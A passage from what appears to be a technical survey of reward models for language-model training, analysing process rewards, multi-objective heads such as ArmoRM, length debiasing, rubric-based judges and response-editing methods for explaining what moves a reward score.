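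Training a language model against a score is a harsher test of that score. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. Some runs used one learned Skywork reward model for every task. Others used hand-designed rewards, with exact matching of the final number for mathematics, unit tests for code, and other measures for the remaining tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in a set of competition problems.

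| Source of rewards | Qwen3-8B, grade school | Qwen3-8B, competition | Llama-3.1-8B, grade school | Llama-3.1-8B, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.0 | 19.8 | 60.5 | 49.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen version | 0.0 | 67.0 | 16.2 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Llama version | 0.0 | 35.8 | 11.3 | 47.6 |
| Hand-designed checks | 95.3 | 53.8 | 42.4 | 40.0 |

Qwen's zero on the grade-school problems may mean that the model stopped writing answers in a form the marking script could find, since a model that solves 67% of competition problems can presumably still do simple arithmetic. Exact-match training would teach the right form directly, because the reward and the final test use the same check, so the grade-school results are not decisive evidence for exact checks. With Llama, the hand-designed rewards made both results worse than before training, so an accurate reward does not guarantee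 a better model.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

An outcome reward model for mathematics gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each intermediate step (definitions from the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, 2025). Most of these models learn from labels of right and wrong instead of preference pairs, so their scores are estimated probabilities, without the arbitrary offset of a Bradley–Terry score.

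*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) gives a precise version of the step score. A marker follows each step, and at marker t the model estimates

q_t = P(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

Some process reward models score each step by the chance that the solution so far will succeed, so a valid step can score low because of an earlier mistake. Others identify the first wrong step instead, which changes how developers combine the scores. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, because the third step repairs a mistake in the second. A developer would use the last score, 0.9, to estimate the chance of success, or the lowest, 0.3, to check whether any step was wrong.

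Paying people to label individual solution steps is expensive. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces step labeling from PRM800K, a 2023 dataset labeled by people, to Math-Shepherd, which automated the process. The automatic method has a language model continue the solution several times from each step and labels the step with the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, so a step gets 0.75 if six of eight succeed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two resulting errors: a wrong step gets a high label when the continuations correct it, and a right step gets a low label when they go wrong later. The labels therefore measure how well a particular language model can finish the solution from that point, which is related to the step's logical validity but not the same.

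Step scores can still be useful. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) used the same reward model with one score per solution and with step scores to flag questions that a language model found difficult. Precision (the share of flagged questions that were difficult) rose from 0.54 with one score per solution to 0.70 with step scores and tuned thresholds. Recall (the share of difficult questions that were flagged) stayed at about 0.9.

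### Does the score depend on the question?

A solution is correct only in relation to a problem, so a reward model that checks correctness should need to see the problem. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on three process models and one outcome model, all open reward models for mathematics. They removed the question, replaced it with another problem's question, changed its numbers, or cut some or all of the solution steps, and measured how far the score moved in either direction.

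Removing the question generally affected the scores least. Changing the question's numbers had a larger effect, especially on grade-school problems, as did cutting the solution down to its final answer. The researchers also used the altered inputs to choose the best of several solutions. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four test sets.

| What the reward model read | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama 8B outcome model, best of 8 | Llama 8B process model, best of 8 |
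|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume, but their results support a weaker claim. Removing the question reduced the benefit of selection by 20% to 30%, and for the Llama outcome model it reduced the benefit as much as removing the first half of the steps did. The Skywork differences are so small that some could be noise.

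The question may also matter so little simply because written solutions usually restate the problem. A step such as "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" contains most of what a marker needs, so a competent human could often grade the solution without seeing the question. The effect of swapping the question isn't evidence against understanding either. Every candidate is then a wrong answer to the question shown, so even a perfect checker would have no basis for choosing between them and would do about as well as no selection, which is roughly what happened with both Llama models.

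The effect of cutting the second half of the steps is also ambiguous because that half usually contains the stated answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) corrupted parts of a chain of reasoning and found that sensitivity to the corruption moved with the answer text when the format changed. It warns that step scores may reward agreement with the stated answer more than a step's contribution to it. Repeating the cuts on solutions that state the answer early would help separate the effect of removing the answer from the effect of removing the steps.

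*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of these edits on two 7-billion-parameter process reward models and also tested changes in style. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average change.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier solution | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
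| Another problem's question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted in the steps | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The results for a swapped question are hard to use. According to the paper's text, Skywork penalised the mismatch heavily and Qwen mostly missed it, but in the paper's table of averages Qwen penalised it more. The other results partly confirm the earlier study: removing the question mattered much less than contradicting it. Tiwari and colleagues go further and describe such models as detectors of fluency. Their own edits are evidence against this, at least for ordinary inputs, because changing the numbers lowers the score sharply but leaves the solution just as fluent, while rewording it hardly affects the score.

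The gap on false assumptions may come from what each model learned to predict. Qwen's model is trained to identify the first wrong step, and an unjustified assumption is a wrong step. Skywork's model estimates the chance of a correct final answer, which an assumption does not necessarily reduce if later steps never use it.

### Logical correctness and the signs that accompany it

High accuracy on pairs does not show whether a score depends on correctness or on something that usually accompanies it, just as it does not separate length from coverage in summaries. In mathematics, a right answer and valid reasoning are hard to separate. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used a strong language model to examine solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that correct answers reached by invalid reasoning were extremely rare. Training data from such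 problems would do little to teach a reward model to distinguish valid reasoning from other features that predict a right answer.

On harder material, correct final answers do seem to be possible without sound reasoning. *PRIME* (2026), which covers mathematics and engineering, compared rewards for the final answer alone with rewards that also required consistent reasoning. The second kind raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes the gain to fewer rewarded "lucky guesses". However, a language model judged the reasoning, so the result shows that its verdicts were useful but does not establish what they measured.

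What counts as a good step may also vary between kinds of problem. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that many designs for step rewards gave no useful training signal, and that the plausible designs differed substantially between linear algebra and logical inference. Those rewards came from rules, heuristics and language-model judges, so the finding is only indirect evidence about trained reward models.

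There is good evidence that some reward models respond to particular errors when little else changes, such as a bug inserted into a program or a number that contradicts the question. Rewarding agreement between the question, the steps and the answer is reasonable, because that agreement is part of being correct. But a solution can be internally consistent and match every number in the question and still use the wrong method. To show that a score tracks logical correctness, researchers would need pairs of solutions that are equally tidy, complete and consistent with the question, but of which only one is valid. Neither Xu's nor Tiwari's edits provide such pairs. Even these pairs would test only the score, not whether any component represents correctness.

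## Separate scores and written criteria for named objectives

If a reward model has a separate score and a visible weight for each objective, developers can see whether a buggy program won because correctness had too little weight or because the model failed to detect the bug. To build such a model, they can train several heads, each on ratings of one named quality, or write the criteria in ordinary language and have a language model judge responses against them. In both cases, people choose and name the objectives in advance, and a score may not measure what its name suggests.

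### Nineteen heads on one backbone

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 heads, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). An ordinary preference pair records only which response won, so a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as one rated 2 and 3. To keep the size of the difference, they trained the heads on absolute ratings, in which a judge scores one response at a time on a named quality. Ratings in the HelpSteer dataset came from 200 annotators in the United States, and those in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4.

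| Dataset | Examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability (all for code) |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One general score |
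| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | One score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own (adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following) |

The five code objectives don't include correctness, and the 19 objectives don't include conciseness or coverage. The closest matches are HelpSteer's general ratings of correctness and verbosity.

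The backbone came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model that had already gone through Bradley–Terry training. Wang and colleagues froze it, so that every prompt and response had a fixed hidden state h, and fitted the weight vector w_i of each head by linear regression on the ratings:

r_i(x, y) = w_i · h(x, y)

They first rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. Each response had ratings only from its own dataset, and the regression skipped the missing ones. Since the heads share only the frozen hidden state h, this amounts to 19 separate regressions. Each head can use only the information from earlier training that it can extract from h with a weighted sum. They kept near-duplicates, such as the two helpfulness objectives, separate because different judges had rated them under different instructions.

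### Subtracting verbosity

Most of the objectives turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, and any weighted average of them would do the same. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective:

r'_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

They chose each λ_i so that the rank correlation between the adjusted objective and verbosity was zero across UltraFeedback. Taken literally, this rule reduces the verbosity objective itself to zero, because subtracting less than all of it leaves a score that still correlates perfectly with verbosity.

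The penalty subtracts a head's estimate of how verbose people would find the response, not its token count. Each λ_i is also the same for every task. A correlation can be zero across a large mixed dataset but positive on some kinds of prompt and negative on others, so the penalty could still reduce the credit longer summaries get for coverage.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Earlier models with several objectives usually combined them with fixed weights. Wang and colleagues considered that too rigid, since safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a harmful answer and much less when it asks for help with mathematics. They added a gating network with three hidden layers. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before any of the response, and its output is 19 weights g_i(x), none of them negative, that sum to one. The final score is

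R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) · r'_i(x, y)

The gating network was trained on preference pairs from ten datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss, while everything else stayed frozen. Nobody labelled which objectives suit which prompts, so the network had to learn the weights from which response won. A learned scale factor, starting at 100, multiplied the scores inside the loss. Without it, two scores between 0 and 1 could differ by at most 1, so the model could not predict a preference with more than 73% confidence.

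Substituting the formulas for the heads, with w_v as the weight vector of the verbosity head, gives

R(x, y) = [Σ g_i(x) · (w_i − λ_i · w_v)] · h(x, y) = w(x) · h(x, y)

apart from constants. For any one prompt the weights g_i(x) are fixed, so the bracket is a single vector. Scoring the responses to that prompt then works exactly as it does in a reward model with one linear head. A different prompt gives a different vector. In ArmoRM, giving summaries and programs different priorities therefore means changing the reward direction between prompts.

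The direction w(x) can only be a weighted average of the 19 adjusted head vectors. The weights can't be negative, so the gating network can't reverse an objective. When a prompt asks for a simple explanation, for example, the network can lower the weight on complexity to zero, but it can't penalize complexity.

An ordinary reward model with a single fixed direction can also specialise by task. Its backbone processes the prompt as well as the response, so the same change to a response can affect h differently in different tasks. ArmoRM can specialise in this way too, and its gate's weights would not show it.

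An invented example with two objectives shows how the weights and the verbosity correction interact. Response A scores 0.8 on correctness and 0.6 on readability, with a verbosity of 0.5. Response B scores 0.6 on correctness and 0.7 on readability, with a verbosity of 0.9. Each score is reduced by a penalty multiplied by the response's verbosity, and the penalty is 0.4 for correctness and 0.3 for readability. The adjusted correctness scores are 0.60 for A and 0.24 for B, and the adjusted readability scores are 0.45 for A and 0.43 for B.

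| Scores used | Weight on correctness / readability | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.63 | A |
| Unadjusted | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.68 | B |
| Adjusted for verbosity | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.30 | A |
| Adjusted for verbosity | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.39 | A |

The weights determine the winner before the correction, but afterwards A leads on both objectives and B cannot win under any weights. Someone who saw the second set of weights and the unadjusted scores would predict the wrong result, so explaining a ranking requires the penalties as well as the weights.

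### Where the gain on RewardBench came from

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024, close to the 89.3 of a 340-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings. The Bradley–Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone scored 83.6.

| RewardBench section | Bradley–Terry baseline | ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
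| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| Prior Sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | +5.4 |

Chat Hard and Reasoning account for over 90% of the net gain. ArmoRM kept the baseline's backbone frozen, so both models compute the same hidden states. The information needed for the better rankings was already in those states, but the baseline's reward head extracted it poorly.

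The comparison doesn't show which change helped. ArmoRM differs from the baseline in its 19 heads, its verbosity correction, its gating network and the extra data used to train them, and Wang and colleagues report no result for any of these alone. Separating them would take at least two more models on the same frozen backbone, one with a single reward head refitted to the gating network's preference pairs and one that combines the 19 heads with fixed weights. If the fixed weights also scored about 89, prompt-dependent weighting would have added nothing. The small loss on Chat and large gain on Chat Hard in the table would also be consistent with the verbosity correction accounting for much of the improvement.

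Overlap between training and test problems may also have contributed to the gain on Reasoning. The gating network's training data included 80,000 pairs from a 2023 project on checking mathematical solutions step by step, and RewardBench's Reasoning section contains mathematics as well as code. The paper reports no check for overlap and doesn't give separate results for mathematics and code. Overlap would matter less than usual because the gating network never receives the response and so can't memorise which solution is right, but it could still learn weights that happen to suit those problems.

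The paper also doesn't list weights for any type of prompt. Its remarks about safety and mathematics explain why the designers wanted a gating network, but they aren't evidence of what the network learned.

### Why the weights and names are hard to read

Even a full table of weights by task would need careful interpretation. If the two helpfulness heads give nearly identical scores, preference pairs can determine their total weight but not how it is split between them, as with length and coverage in the summary example. The split then depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's random initialization. A higher weight on UltraFeedback helpfulness for code than for summaries might therefore reflect different priorities or only a different split between two interchangeable heads.

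An objective's contribution to the gap between two responses is its weight multiplied by the difference in its scores, so the weight alone doesn't show how much the objective matters. For example, a weight of 0.5 on an objective where the responses differ by 0.02 adds 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 on one where they differ by 0.3 adds 0.03. Averaging these products over many pairs would describe a task better than averaging the weights, although the split between correlated heads would still be arbitrary.

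A head's name may also not describe what it measures. Each head estimates the rating that a particular judge gave under particular instructions, and regression uses whatever in the hidden state predicts that rating. The code-readability head learned from a language model's ratings of code. If that model tended to give working, well-explained programs high marks for everything, the head may respond to correctness or explanation as much as to clear naming in the code. The head can also influence the scores of summaries, because the gating network may give it weight on any prompt, even though it was not trained on readability ratings of summaries.

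Pairs such as the terse and commented programs in the previous section would test this. Inserting a bug should lower only the correctness score, and renaming the variables should lower only the readability score. Wang and colleagues tested the model only on RewardBench, which checks the final ranking and not the individual heads. The same doubt applies to Themis, where the criterion is named in the instruction instead of having its own head.

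### A head trained to absorb length

ArmoRM subtracts verbosity after its heads have learned. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, dealt with length during training. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head on the same backbone, and both learn from ordinary preference pairs through the sum of their scores. An additional loss separates them:

|ρ(r_quality, length)| − ρ(r_length, length)

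Here ρ is the correlation across a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another penalty pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards being at right angles to each other. The developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning. They contrast this with Wu and colleagues' 2023 work on fine-grained feedback, which learned rewards from several types of preference and combined them all.

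On a test set drawn from human-rated conversations, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The drop in correlation suggests that the effect of length was almost completely removed, but the separate accuracies on pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one suggest otherwise. People chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, and this figure can be combined with those accuracies to calculate how often each model did.

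| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer response | Accuracy when people chose the shorter response | Share of pairs in which the model prefers the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 86.8% | 39.3% | about 78% |
| ODIN's quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% | about 73% |

So the quality head still scores the longer response higher more often than people choose it. When people chose the shorter response, the head gives the longer one a higher score more than half the time.

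A likely reason is that the correlation covers responses to different prompts, while a preference compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1.0 and 2.0, and another has responses of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score across all four is zero, yet the longer response to each prompt scores one point higher. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so training can cancel the overall correlation by lowering the scores for prompts that tend to get long responses. Measuring the correlation within each prompt would avoid this problem. ArmoRM's correction also relies on a correlation across a whole dataset, although its heads are less free to shift a prompt's scores because they learned from absolute ratings.

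The quality head was still useful in training. Eight students compared language models trained with it against models trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit length penalty. They preferred the *ODIN* models at all three response lengths tested, and the advantage grew with length.

### Questions in place of heads

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, stated the objectives as questions to a language model. They wrote 13 features, including factuality, readability, sufficient detail and repetitiveness, and had either GPT-3.5 or the smaller Flan-T5-XL score every response on each. They then standardised the scores and fitted a coefficient a_c for each feature:

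P(A beats B) = σ(Σ a_c · [r_c(A) − r_c(B)])

This model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, and its score is a weighted sum of features described in words. As in the 1973 model of paired comparisons, a researcher chooses the features, but here a language model measures them. The model has only 14 coefficients, including one for response length, so it has little capacity to overfit. Two versions fitted to separate halves of the data gave consistent scores once each had more than 500 examples, whereas conventional reward models disagreed much more.

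To compare the approaches, Go and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt and had each model pick one. The Claude 2 language model, standing in for human raters, then compared the pick with a random response from the same 16. On a set of assistant conversations, Claude 2 preferred the pick 81% of the time when GPT-3.5 scored the features, 74% when Flan-T5-XL scored them, and 59% when Flan-T5-XL was instead trained as an ordinary reward model. On StackExchange questions, the two Flan-T5-XL models were close, at 58% and 56% respectively.

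The coefficients can be hard to interpret. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest were helpfulness (0.246), sufficient detail (0.235) and factuality (0.187). The labels recorded which response people found more helpful, so a large coefficient on helpfulness does little to explain what made a response helpful. With Flan-T5-XL as the scorer, the largest coefficient (0.420) was for a feature called "fail-to-consider-context". A positive coefficient here makes sense only if a high score means that the response did consider the context, and in the paper's examples the better answers do score higher on this feature.

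The feature scores need checking as well as the coefficients, because a feature defined in words can measure its subject poorly. In one of those examples, which asked about the history of the Mona Lisa, one response correctly attributed the painting to Leonardo da Vinci, and another attributed it to a late 18th-century painter whose name sounds invented. GPT-3.5 scored the correct response higher on factuality, at 1.69 standard deviations above the average response, but it also scored the false one 0.28 above average. A stronger scorer would presumably do better.

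### Rubrics written for each prompt

Compositional preference models use the same questions for every prompt. Recent methods write a new list of criteria, a rubric, for each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt for medical and scientific questions, usually with a reference answer to work from, and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During reinforcement learning, a judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

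r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. With a single criterion, such as passing all the tests, the formula reduces to the all-or-nothing reward used for code.

Because this method uses a weighted average, no criterion is a requirement, and a buggy program can tie with a correct one even when the rubric calls correctness essential. Suppose the rubric for the two programs that return the largest number in a list has an essential criterion (weight 1.0) that the function works for every non-empty list, an important one (0.7) that the names are clear, and an optional one (0.3) that there are comments. The terse program is correct but meets only the first criterion, so it scores 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5. The commented program has a bug but meets the other two, so it scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5.

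Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall, though it gives up the decomposition. Readers can still see the criteria, but not how much each one contributed to the rating.

The table shows how language models trained with such overall ratings did on 1,000 held-out medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores responses against criteria written by physicians.

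| Judge's guidance during training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the right-hand column, the judge saw the reference answer when there was no rubric, and the rubric's writer saw it when there was one. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. A written rubric therefore helped about as much as a reference answer, and the two together helped more. Some of this gain may come from using rubrics in both training and testing, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both in the main experiments. A smaller improvement on multiple-choice science questions, up to 7% in relative terms, is better evidence that the models learned more than how to satisfy that judge.

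The importance labels did not visibly help. Removing them raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls instead left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The number of criteria seems to have mattered more than their stated priority. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. This is evidence that useful criteria differ between prompts, but it concerns what makes a good training signal, not what an ordinary reward model has learned.

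Rubrics can also supplement checkable rewards. A reward for the right answer alone does not penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, but the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that do.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived criteria from preference pairs. They showed a language model a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and asked for a rubric, a list of criteria that explain the choice. The criteria were either hard rules stated in the prompt, such as a limit on paragraphs, or general principles, such as staying focused. The same model then judged the pair using the rubric, and they kept the rubric only if the model's judgment matched the original label. They used the remaining data to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write rubrics from prompts alone and another to compare two responses using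 a rubric.

Together the two models averaged 70.1% across reward-model benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without the training. But the judge also learned from preference labels, so the gain reflects both better rubrics and ordinary preference training. The filter can also keep rubrics that made no difference, because a judge that would have picked the right response anyway will still pick it when given any harmless rubric. The main experiments don't test how much the criteria mattered by scoring the same pairs with no rubric or with another prompt's rubric.

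### Do the written criteria determine the verdict?

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, would reverse its verdict when they rewrote one criterion to mean the opposite and kept the medical conversation and response the same. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of responses from one language model and 32.2% from another.

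Even a perfect judge might not reach 100%. If a criterion asks for the correct dose and its reversal asks for an incorrect one, a response that mentions no dose fails both. The judge also did poorly when the criterion stayed fixed and the response changed from satisfying it to violating it. It reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs. The low figures may therefore reflect a weak judge or flawed test material more than a specific tendency to ignore criteria. Bagaria and colleagues also found that a classifier could predict verdicts better than chance from the criterion's text alone. A judge that applies criteria properly could also produce this result, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

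Stronger judges appear to follow the criteria much more closely. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models judge security reports containing planted flaws, and a report passed only if it met every check. They repeated the experiment on two sets of outputs that people had labelled for consistency with a source.

| Outputs | Checks | Correct outputs passed | Flawed outputs caught |
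|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports | 6 written by hand | 95.8% | 100% |
| Security reports | 12 written by a model | 4.2% | 100% |
| Summaries of chats and meetings | None | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| Summaries of chats and meetings | 10 written by a model | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Answers and news summaries | None | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Answers and news summaries | 10 written by a model | 41.2% | 95.0% |

The model-written checks for security reports failed correct reports because they required things the task did not include, such as advice on fixing the problem. Changing the judge changed these checklists' results by only a few points. The best evidence that individual checks worked comes from adding the hand-written checks in stages. Two checks caught 52.1% of the flawed reports, four caught 74.0% and six caught them all, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed the same. The researchers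 wrote those checks for flaws they had planted themselves, so subtler flaws would be a harder test.

The rule for combining the answers also matters. For another model-written rubric, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, with no change to the judge's answers. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the same request, even when the response stays the same. Judging each criterion separately avoids this problem but takes more requests to the judge.

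When every check must pass, Asgari and colleagues can divide responsibility for a failure exactly. They use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. If the checks are added in random order, the verdict changes to "fail" at the first check that the output fails. If the output fails three checks, each is equally likely to come first, so each receives a third of the responsibility. A check's credit for catching errors is the sum of its shares over flawed outputs, and its blame for false alarms is the sum over correct outputs.

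Two checks that always fail together each get half the credit. This split is still a convention, but it is the same every time, unlike the weights on ArmoRM's duplicate heads. Counting the errors that only a given check catches shows whether it could be removed. When a model reviewed its own rubrics, it deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught an error that no other check caught, and only 2 had caused any false alarm. The calculation takes the judge's answers as given, so it can't show whether a "no" on a readability check had anything to do with readability.

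Criteria with the same wording and weights can also be stricter for one task than for another. The same ten checks passed 48.8% of faithful news summaries but only 33.8% of faithful answers to questions. One check prohibited inferences beyond what the source directly supports, and it alone failed more than half of the 40 faithful answers. Answering a question from several passages requires light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

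## Editing responses to find what moves the score

Response editing works on any reward model that returns a score, even if its weights are secret. It doesn't require anyone to build the objectives into the scoring, as separate heads and written rubrics do. An investigator changes one attribute of a response, such as its length or tone, keeps everything else as close to the original as possible, and records how much the score changes. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the unknown offset in the scores cancels.

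### The average effect of an attribute

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, treat this as a question of cause and effect. Take an attribute that a response either has or lacks, and imagine two versions of each response, Y(1) with the attribute and Y(0) without it, that are identical in every other respect. The average effect of the attribute is

E[r(x, Y(1)) − r(x, Y(0))]

where E is the average over prompts and responses. A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other.

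It is tempting to skip the writing and compare responses that are naturally long with responses that are naturally short. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each relevant fact and subtracts 0.5 if the response is long. Four responses to one prompt then score as follows:

| Response | Facts | Natural length | Score | Score after changing only the length | Effect of being long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
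| A | 4 | Long | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 3 | Long | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 2 | Short | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 1 | Short | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Editing the responses shows that length lowers the score by half a point. Comparing the naturally long responses, which average 3.0, with the short ones, which average 1.5, makes length appear to add 1.5 points. The long responses score higher because they contain more facts, and collecting more responses of the same kind would not remove the error.

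In this example, the penalty is the same for every response. In a real reward model, shortening long responses may change the score by a different amount than lengthening short ones, so Reber and colleagues also define separate averages for responses that originally have the attribute and those that don't.

### Edits that reverse a preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues introduced contrastive explanations in 2024. Their method takes one pair of responses, edits them to change broad attributes from a preset list, such as correctness, clarity and informativeness, and checks whether the reward model's preference changes. If changing the clarity reverses the preference, clarity helps explain that choice.

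Whether a preference reverses also depends on how close the two scores were. An edit that adds 0.5 to the losing response's score reverses the preference if the gap was 0.3, but not if it was 2.0. Testing only a preset list of attributes misses any preference that nobody thought to include. Each new pair of responses also needs a new set of edits for every attribute.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used contrastive explanations as a baseline on three reward models. GPT-4o picked three attributes from the preset list for each pair, and a rewriting model then added each attribute to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both edits moved the score in the predicted direction for only 19% to 23% of the attributes. The attributes GPT-4o picked did poorly on this test, but the result is little evidence for or against the original method, which looks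 for reversed preferences.

### Rewriting twice

Language models are useful for editing responses, but they seldom change only what they were asked to change. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. If the original response has typos and the edited one doesn't, the difference in score includes the effect of correcting them.

Their remedy is to rewrite the response a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. For a response that starts with the attribute, the estimate is

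r(x, rewritten without it, then with it again) − r(x, rewritten without it)

One example tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it should not. The original review began with "It", was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with "Great", had no typos and scored −5.6, so comparing it with the original suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite began with "It" again, still had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

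Reber and colleagues repeated this on many reviews, adding more and more typos to those that began with a vowel. The estimates from natural responses and from single rewrites both moved further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it. They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should again be about zero. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the estimate from natural reviews changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate changed slightly, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed about the same.

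They then tested several leading models from RewardBench on film reviews, answers to general questions and assistant responses. Comparing natural responses gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. One of the models was the company NCSOFT's attempt to remove length and other biases from an earlier model, FsfairX. The double rewrite indicated that it had improved less than the natural comparison suggested, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

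Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of comparing natural responses. This can't be true of every reward model. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, people edited the summaries, and the reward models still undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter.

The double rewrite is valid if the editor's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit and add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. Typo correction fits the first requirement well because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions. Edits to length fit it less well because an editor may add facts when lengthening a response and drop some when shortening it, so the two rewrites could still differ in content. The wording of the instruction matters too, since "more helpful" and "more helpful, with additional information" describe different attributes. Reber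 and colleagues judged the quality of the rewrites mainly by reading them.

### Training a model to propose explanations

To find explanations that nobody had listed in advance, He and colleagues train a language model, the explainer, to read a pair of responses and name specific behaviours that may have earned the higher score, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

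The explainer first learned from 4,825 pairs that GPT-4o had explained. It then proposed several behaviours for each of 4,000 more pairs. To test each behaviour, a rewriting model added it to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passed if adding it raised the score and removing it lowered the score. Further training made the explainer more likely to propose behaviours that pass.

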